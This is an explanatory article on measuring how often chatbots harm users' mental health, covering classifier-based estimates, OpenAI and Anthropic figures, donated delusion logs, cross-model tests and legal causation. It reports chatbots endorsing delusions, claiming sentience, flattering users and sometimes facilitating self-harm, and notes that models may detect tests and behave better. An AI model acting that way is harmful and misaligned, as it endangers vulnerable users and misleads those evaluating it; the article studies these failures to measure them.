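Reading the flagged conversations is often more practical. Reviewers who read all 1,090 can find the 90 real events and discard the false alarms without needing to know the specificity, but they will not find the ten events that were never flagged. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none of those ten, and by the rule of three, finding none is compatible with up to 300 missed events.

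### Sampling by classifier score

Most classifiers produce a score as well as a yes or no. Investigators can divide conversations into bands by score and check a larger fraction of the high-scoring ones, which is called stratified sampling. They then multiply up the number of events in each band. For example, with 5,000 human checks:

| Score | Conversations | Checked | Real events found | Estimated total |
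|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 60 |
| Medium | 19,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 38 |
| Low | 980,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 98 events per million conversations, close to the true rate of 100. If people had instead checked 5,000 conversations chosen purely at random, they would probably have found no events.

The 95 per cent interval for the two upper bands together runs from about 65 to 160 events. The estimate for the low band is much less certain. Finding no events in 2,500 conversations is compatible with almost 1,200 among the band's 980,000, and a single event in that sample would have raised the estimate by 392. Investigators would need to check about 30,000 low-scoring conversations to bring the upper limit for this band down to 100.

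Social media platforms already measure harmful content this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy, so a violating post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

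Pinterest samples posts with a probability that depends on their views and a risk score, then weights each sampled post to correct for its chance of selection. Every post can be selected, even one with a low score. Using the risk score increased the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it also narrowed the interval around the estimate by 46 per cent. Relying on the score too heavily made the interval much wider again, because low-scoring violations then rarely enter the sample and have a very large weight when they do.

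At Pinterest, a language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled posts a day for each policy, and people check some of the labels. This makes large samples affordable but reintroduces false positives. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent nearly doubles the estimate. Pinterest normally monitors the uncorrected figure, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Its staff treat any sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

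Pinterest's prevalence figures correlate only weakly with confirmed reports from users. This is further evidence that complaint counts are a poor guide to how often something happens. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with those of other platforms.

### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT:

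| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

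Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* concluded that "millions of people" send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm each week. Each category accounts for 0.15 per cent of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people. Adding the two gives 2.4 million, but OpenAI notes that some users show signs of both, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 million.

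OpenAI describes the figures as an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. OpenAI did not publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, its sample size or any uncertainty intervals, and did not say whether it had corrected the estimates for false positives. If it had not, the true shares could be several times lower.

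False positives especially inflate rates per user, because each message is another chance for a user to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless messages, then each week it will wrongly flag about 0.1 per cent of users who send 100 messages, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania.

All these figures measure the state of the user. For ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use, OpenAI gave only relative changes, such as the 65 to 80 per cent fall in undesired responses after the October update. A fall of 65 per cent could be from 20 per cent to 7, or from 2 per cent to 0.7. The absolute failure rates OpenAI published come from deliberately hard tests, so they can't be used as the failure rate in ordinary use.

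OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new percentages. If the shares hadn't changed, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time would have included 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the shares may well have changed, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the October ones. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

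### Anthropic's study of Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, published much more about their method. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales from "none" to "severe". No human read the raw conversations in this sample.

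One scale measured reality distortion potential, the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs. A severe rating means Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or provided fabricated information, and the user rarely objected. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) received this rating. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about 1 in 300.

The study also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. It found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Of the published rates, this one comes closest to measuring subsequent harm. Sharma and colleagues consider it a likely lower bound, because many people never return to tell Claude what happened. But false positives could also make it too high, and the researchers had only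 a handful of confirmed examples to check this classifier against.

Sampling error contributes little to the uncertainty about the rate of severe reality distortion. The estimate of 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives an interval of 0.072 to 0.080 per cent if the classifier made no errors.

The classifier's errors are a bigger concern. To validate the severity ratings, a human labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the human in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96 per cent. Even a one-level error matters when counting severe conversations, because a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" is a false positive.

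Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure specificity. Even if Opus had made no false "severe" ratings among them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 6 per cent by the rule of three. At that rate, the 110,233 conversations Opus rated would produce about 6,600 false alarms, almost six times the 1,140 severe ratings it gave. The validation therefore can't rule out that most of those ratings were false alarms, though it doesn't suggest that they were.

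The results contained some visible errors. One scale measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". But in the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, users demanded that Claude call them "Master".

The first screening step causes errors in the other direction, because it drops some conversations that should be counted. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it dropped about 12 per cent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it dropped the same share of severe reality distortion in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the rate from 0.076 to about 0.086 per cent. But the miss rate may differ in the main sample, because rated conversations are not typical. The screen removed 78 per cent of them, compared with 93 per cent of the main sample.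 Sharma and colleagues advise against treating any of their rates as precise.

### Why these figures cannot rank ChatGPT and Claude

The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis or mania and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent for severe reality distortion is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude gave a harmful kind of reply, whether or not the user was ill.

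The units differ too. If each of Claude's users had five conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly across users, nearly 0.4 per cent of users would have a severe conversation each week. This weekly rate per user is five times the rate per conversation, although Claude's behaviour is the same in both.

Even with a common definition and unit, overall rates can differ because people use the products for different things. On Claude, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Two chatbots could each have a rate of 8 per cent in personal conversations and 1 per cent in all others. If personal conversations made up 10 per cent of use on one and 50 per cent on the other, their overall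 rates would be 1.7 and 4.5 per cent. Investigators should therefore compare rates within each topic, or standardise overall rates by topic as they would by age.

The classifier may also make more mistakes on one product than on another. Role-play is a common source of false alarms, because a character's despair can look like the user's own. Suppose the classifier's specificity is 99.9 per cent on a general chatbot but only 99 per cent on a companion app full of role-play. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations on both, the classifier will flag conversations on the app about nine times as often.

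Each product therefore needs its own human checks. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an experiment that compared two conditions with 300 items each. After each condition was corrected separately, the difference between them had an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to show which condition had the higher rate. A larger calibration set would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that error rates from one dataset apply to another.

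Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots. If OpenAI and Anthropic ran the same classifier on random samples from the same week, and people checked both sets of results, they could produce the first fair comparison of how often the two products confirm delusions.

### From conversations to user-years

To compare log-based rates with cases per user-year, investigators need to convert the units. Suppose that a chatbot's users have an average of 200 conversations a year, and that 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe. The average number of severe conversations is then

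> 200 / 1,300 = 0.15 per user-year

This holds however the severe conversations are distributed. The share of users who have at least one is a different matter. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the share is

> 1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^200 = 14 per cent

But a person with a delusion is likely to return to it repeatedly. If each affected user has ten severe conversations a year, only 1.5 per cent of users are affected. If each has 50, the share is 0.3 per cent. The rate per conversation is the same in all these cases, so it can't show whether a chatbot affects one user in seven or one in 300.

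The clustering can be extreme. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong, with an average of 250 conversations and more than 20,000 messages each. If 1,000 typical users each have 200 conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 1,300 gives 154 severe conversations. A single user with 250 conversations, half of them severe, would account for 125 of the 154.

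Weekly figures have the same problem. If the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent were the same people every week, the annual share would also be 0.15 per cent. If every user instead had the same independent risk each week, the annual share would be 7.5 per cent.

Clustering also makes intervals too narrow, because 50 conversations with one user contain less information than 50 conversations with different users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a similar problem, since many of its pairs of comments came from the same paper, so it calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. For chatbots, investigators could resample whole users.

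The best solution is to sample users from the start and follow all their conversations for a year. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for measuring how many Pinterest users see at least one violating post a day, but leave it to future work. Using this approach for chatbots would mean linking a person's most private conversations over a long period, which is much more intrusive than classifying isolated ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations for privacy reasons.

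### Donated logs

Moore and colleagues did not have access to a company's logs, so they asked people to donate their own. They recruited participants through a survey, public announcements, word of mouth and referrals from journalists, and received other logs through the Human Line Project. They then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

All 19 remaining logs therefore contain delusions by design. The study has no denominator, so it can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users or which product causes more of them. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the conversations, but the model's popularity and the choice of recruitment channels could explain that. Moore and colleagues had too little data even to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.

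The logs do show in detail what happened in these cases. A language model searched 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of content. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. It also found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent.

These percentages are approximate. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of 560 messages that the researchers labelled themselves. Its agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.57) was slightly lower than the agreement among the humans (0.61).

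Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for the most sensitive content. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Their review removed false alarms but didn't find the messages the model had missed, and the researchers had set a strict threshold for flagging, which made misses more likely.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent, which is only about seven replies, and several of those could have been to the same person.

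The 69 confirmed messages are 0.018 per cent of all messages in the logs, while OpenAI's estimate for the whole of ChatGPT is 0.05 per cent. Even if only half of the messages in the logs came from users, the confirmed messages would be no more than about 0.035 per cent of user messages. People in severe delusional episodes are unlikely to express suicidal thoughts less often than the average user, so the two classifiers probably use different criteria. This is another reason not to compare rates from different classifiers.

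Donated logs also lack a comparison group. Messages expressing romantic interest, for example, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved might both write more and receive more such messages.

A case-control study could show which features are specific to harmful conversations. The donated logs would be the cases, and the controls would be logs from people who used the same model about as heavily without coming to harm. If the chatbot also attributed grand significance to the control users in 37.5 per cent of its messages, that alone could not explain why the 19 users became delusional and the control users did not.

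## Testing products on the same conversations

Conversation logs show how a chatbot answers its own users, who may differ from another chatbot's users. Researchers can remove that difference by sending the same messages to every product. If one chatbot usually agrees with a fictional man who says his neighbours are spying on him, and another usually doesn't, differences between their users can't explain the result.

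Such a test measures how often a product fails in a given situation, which is one factor in the excess rate, c. It doesn't show how often the situation arises or how often a failure leads to harm. It also doesn't measure exposure, the background rate or the reporting probability.

### Single messages, fixed histories and simulated users

The simplest test uses single messages. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which researchers sent each of three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral messages of similar length. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for replies to the psychotic messages as for replies to the neutral ones. For GPT-5 Auto, the newer paid version, they were nine times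 as high.

The two ratios don't show which version did better, because each uses that version's own replies to neutral messages as its baseline. For example, if the free version answered 2 per cent of neutral messages poorly, a ratio of 43 would mean that it answered 47 per cent of psychotic messages poorly. If GPT-5 answered 10 per cent of neutral messages poorly, a ratio of nine would mean that it answered 50 per cent of psychotic messages poorly. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* also compared the versions directly and reported that GPT-5 did better than the free product, although the confidence intervals for the three versions' rates of poor replies overlapped.

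Single messages can't show what happens as a delusion develops. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, therefore tested five models using the same conversation history. One of the researchers had played Lee, a fictional depressed man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The models answered test messages with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. Each model treated the earlier replies as its own. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written a reply, scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and on safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

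In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the histories of 18 of the people who had donated their logs. They had 16 models write a new reply to each of the user's messages. The user's next message always came from the original log, so a model's replies never affected it.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play the user. Their 30 user profiles combine five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. They ran each profile three times on each of nine chatbots from five companies, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another language model scored each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

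A simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes, so an early mistake can lead to worse ones, as it might with a real person. But this also means the products no longer answer the same messages. The simulated users in this study were also told to provoke failures, so the scores measure behaviour under pressure.

A fixed script keeps the conversations from diverging. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses scripts in which the user's first delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6 and harden in turns 7 to 9. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes the chatbot part of the delusion, and warns that each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a worsening illness.

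### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Three of these studies compare several companies:

| Study | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Who scored the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, then GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude |
| Nicholls and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o | People |
| DelusionEval | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.1 |

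All three place a version of Grok at the bottom and recent GPT and Claude models near the top, but they differ on whether GPT or Claude is better. In the *Nature Medicine* study, where lower scores are better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 3.02. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 did much better than Claude Opus 4.7. In both studies, the better of the two models came from the company whose model did the scoring.

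That could be a coincidence, since the studies tested different versions. Nicholls and colleagues, who used human raters, found no significant difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for favouritism by repeating Claude's test with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below 3.02, and they concluded that favouritism doesn't explain its lead. But they repeated the test only for Claude, so we don't know how far apart the two models would have been if GPT-5 had judged both.

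The order of the other models depends on the type of failure. DelusionEval gives these percentages for each company's larger recent model and for the older GPT-4o:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm | Facilitates self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8% | 17.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0% |
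| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

A product's overall score depends on the mix of situations that the researchers chose. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, endorses delusions less often than Gemini, but it also discourages self-harm less often. On a test split evenly between delusions and self-harm, Qwen would fail 51 per cent of the time and Gemini 47 per cent. If three quarters of the test concerned delusions and the rest self-harm, Qwen would fail 35 per cent of the time and Gemini 40 per cent.

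Moore and colleagues advise against comparing model families, because the companies released them at different times. The different release dates are a good reason not to use this table to judge which company has improved fastest, but they matter less to someone choosing between products available on the same day.

### From test scores to rates of harm

To project a product's real-world risk from a test, investigators need two more quantities for each type of situation:

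> harm per conversation = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the product fails in it × how often a failure leads to harm)

Multiplying the result by the number of conversations per user-year gives an estimate of c. Suppose that product A is a general assistant and product B is a companion app:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crises per million conversations | 500 | 3,000 |
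| Delusions per million conversations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate on the test, in both situations | 20% | 10% |
| Failures in a suicidal crisis that lead to harm | 1% | 1% |
| Failures with a delusion that lead to harm | 2% | 2% |
| Cases per million conversations | 1.4 | 5 |

For A, the calculation is

> 500 × 0.2 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 1.4

Product B fails half as often as product A on the test but causes 3.6 times as many cases per conversation, because its users are far more often in crisis or deluded.

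The test can't show whether B's design helped to cause those crises and delusions, so it can't show whether B is the more dangerous product. If B's users were already unwell when they arrived, they are better off with B, since the same conversations on A would lead to 10 cases per million.

Researchers know least about how often a failure leads to harm, and that rate may also differ between products. A bad reply from a companion that someone has trusted for months could do more damage than the same reply from a search assistant. The formula also leaves out the harm that good replies prevent, and harms such as growing dependence that can arise from conversations in which no single reply breaks a rule.

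The formula helps to interpret a conflict between test results and harm reports. ChatGPT had about 12 times as many Human Line Project reports per user as Gemini. Yet in DelusionEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model for most of the period in which the reported harm began, endorsed delusions in 59.8 per cent of replies, compared with 36.7 per cent for GPT-4o. On this evidence, a lower failure rate does not explain why Gemini had so few reports. People may have confided in Gemini less often, or been less likely to report harm from it. The test may also understate ChatGPT's failure rate, because it used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the sycophantic update.

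None of these studies tested Character.AI, the other product whose report rate stood out.

### How tests differ from real use

Most of these tests last between one and 20 turns, which is far too short given that people who reported harm to the Human Line Project had typically used a chatbot for a year. Longer histories affect models differently. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with the full history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies as the history grew. A test without history would have understated the difference between GPT-4o and those two models.

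A good model can also perform worse in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Even these longer excerpts are a small fraction of the full logs.

Most excerpts in DelusionEval came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the test puts Claude or Gemini in the middle of conversations they might never have reached. The researchers also chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate of delusion-related behaviour was 50.3 per cent, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original logs. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6 per cent, so about half of its apparent improvement over the logs also appears when GPT-4o answers again.

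Part of that drop may come from features the test leaves out, such as memory of earlier conversations and the system prompt, which is the company's hidden instructions to the model. Researchers usually test models through developer access, which lets them send thousands of messages automatically but may omit these features. To measure the difference, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran the same 14 scenarios, each 20 turns long, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through developer access. In the app, assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand.

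GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through developer access as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through developer access than in the app. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Testing only through developer access would have put that ratio at roughly six or more. GPT-4o was worse either way, but errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two products that are closer together.

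Differences of this kind persist in newer models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including one from the GPT-6 family, and found lower hostility scores through developer access than in the consumer interface. This is another reason to test the product people use, although the scores don't show how the models handle a crisis.

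Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Tested through the same developer access, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but roughly the reverse by early October. Investigators therefore can't rely on an October test to explain a case from August.

Graders also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between their two human graders' scores, the same as between pairs of clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study. The language model that scored those conversations agreed slightly better with individual clinicians (0.49). Nicholls and colleagues got much better agreement, with a reliability of 0.86, after training their raters on sample replies. Random disagreement mostly makes differences between products harder to detect. A grader biased toward one company's style is a bigger problem,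 because a larger test won't correct for it.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If one product does this more than another, it will look safer than it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, and clinicians rated 80 per cent of the exchanges as plausible or genuine. But a chatbot can detect a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it. Moore and colleagues worry that their anonymised excerpts contain clues to the test, because the anonymising software sometimes replaced a first name with a full name and professional title.

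### Replaying ordinary conversations

Companies can avoid several of these problems by testing a new model on a random sample of recent conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Because the sample reflects ordinary use, the result depends on both how often situations arise and how often the model fails in them.

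After each release, the researchers compared these predictions with the real rates. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before, were right 54 per cent of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. This is the best available evidence that scores on hard tests are a poor guide to real-world rates, although it comes from successive models of one company and covers many kinds of misbehaviour.

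The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, when the real rate was 35.2. For that model, assuming that the rates would not change was about as accurate overall. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, especially in how the model uses tools. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in the tests as in real use.

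OpenAI's mental-health update of October 2025 allows a similar comparison. In this table, the middle column comes from the failure rates that OpenAI published for its hard tests:

| Type of conversation | Fall in failures on hard tests | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

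Here the hard tests showed the correct direction of change each time. But for psychosis they suggested that 11 per cent of the earlier failures remained, while the estimate for real use was 35 per cent, so a projection from the tests would have understated the remaining failures by a factor of about three.

Comparing companies this way is harder because each has only its own logs. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the predictions weaker but still useful. Outsiders could replay these conversations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That would hold the users constant, but it wouldn't measure how often each product's own users are in crisis.

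### Failures too rare for a test set

The *Nature Medicine* study ran 90 conversations on each chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score of 1.02 is too low for any of its conversations to have scored above 3, so none went seriously wrong. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious failure in such conversations could still be up to 3 per cent. A product with a million at-risk conversations a week would have 100 failures a week even if it failed in only 1 in 10,000. To rule out a rate that high, researchers would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure.

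Small tests miss failures partly because a model can answer the same message differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 1.6 to 64 per cent. The ranking of the two models also depended on the number of attempts. Llama had complied with fewer requests than Qwen at first, but with more after about 1,000 attempts.

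Importance sampling makes such estimates cheaper. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely it is from the original:

> estimated probability = (sum of the weights of all harmful replies) / (number of replies sampled)
>
> weight = probability of the reply from the original model / its probability from the altered model

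Suppose the original gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy 1 time in 5. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 5 per cent chance of containing any harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

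Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that needs only the replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three rounds and 30 per cent of the final group reach the target, the probability is

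> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

The method needed as few as 200 replies to produce an estimate, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far, the researchers have applied it only to excessively long or repetitive replies. Their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often something happens in real use. Applying the method to suicidal crises would require a way to generate realistic messages like those people in crisis write.

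For even rarer outputs, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a better way to score competing estimates. It also warns that a common simplifying assumption about a model's internal activity tends to make rare outputs look more likely than they are.

All these probabilities apply to particular prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to predict rare floods from ordinary ones, to extrapolate from tested prompts to new ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the same approach to predict the worst failures among far more queries than the test contained. Its forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which is doubtful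 for someone months into a delusion, whose messages may be unlike any in the test.

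## From a higher risk to the cause of one case

Rates and test scores describe groups of people or conversations, but a family or a court wants to know what caused one death. Lawyers use "general causation" for the claim that a product can cause a kind of harm. A second claim is that the product raises the rate of that harm among its users. A third, which lawyers call "individual" or "specific causation", is that the product caused a particular person's harm. Proving one of these claims does not prove the next.

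A product can cause a harm without raising the rate of that harm. Frontal airbags in American cars killed about 300 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, but they saved tens of thousands of others and so lowered the overall death rate. If a chatbot drove one user to suicide and talked two others out of it, its excess rate, c, would be negative even though it had caused a death.

A higher rate of harm among a product's users doesn't show which of them the product harmed. For example, Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine probably caused more than 40 of the 59 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome that followed it within 21 days, but the figures can't show which ones.

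Individual causation can also be clear when nobody has measured a rate. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit from October 2026 in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive. Doctors know that stopping such a drug can cause fatal seizures. If the chat log and medical records confirm the allegation, a court wouldn't need the death rate among people who ask ChatGPT about medication. In cases of suicide or psychosis, the causal chain from a reply to the harm is rarely as short and well understood.

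### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of users' cases that would not have occurred without the product. Users come to harm at a rate of b + c, and would do so at a rate of b without it, so the rate ratio against no use, RR, is (b + c) / b. The fraction is then

> c / (b + c) = (RR − 1) / RR

| Rate ratio | Cases, if 100 would occur anyway | Additional cases | Attributable fraction |
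|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

In an American civil case, the claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. A claimant whose only evidence is the rate ratio therefore needs a ratio above 2. *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post by the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman on the blog Tortini, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's version of this argument from litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Weinstein added that a government agency may restrict a substance on a much lower probability.

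Courts disagree about the rule. In 1982 a federal court in California applied it to swine flu vaccination and Guillain-Barré syndrome, according to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warns its members that defendants may raise "an alleged necessity for doubling of risk".

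If courts apply the rule strictly, a product can cause very large harm without a single claim succeeding. If a chatbot raised the suicide rate of 800 million users by 5 per cent, it would cause about 3,600 deaths a year, but the family of any user who died by suicide could show only a 5 per cent probability that the chatbot had caused the death.

The formula also needs an unconfounded rate ratio comparing use with no use, and nobody seems to have one for chatbots and suicide or psychosis. A ratio comparing two chatbots can't replace it. Chance adds further uncertainty, so a ratio of 3 with an interval from 1.5 to 6 would put the fraction anywhere from 33 to 83 per cent.

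### Cases that the fraction leaves out

In 1988 the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins argued that the attributable fraction can be much smaller than the probability of causation. The attributable fraction includes only excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. But the exposure may also have helped to cause illness in people who would otherwise have fallen ill later in the period. Greenland and Robins use the term "etiologic case" for every case to which the exposure contributed.

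Suppose 100 people in a group would have a first psychotic episode within five years without a chatbot, 20 of them each year. With the chatbot, 150 people do, so the rate ratio is about 1.5 and the fraction is 33 per cent. But suppose the chatbot also brought the episode forward by a year or more for 60 of the original 100. It then contributed to 110 of the 150 cases, or 73 per cent. A court that relied on the five-year totals would reject all 150 claims, although most would be justified.

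The fraction also understates the share of cases a product caused when the product prevents other cases. If a chatbot causes 80 cases and prevents 30, the total again rises from 100 to 150 and the fraction is again 33 per cent, but the chatbot caused 80 of the 150 cases, or 53 per cent.

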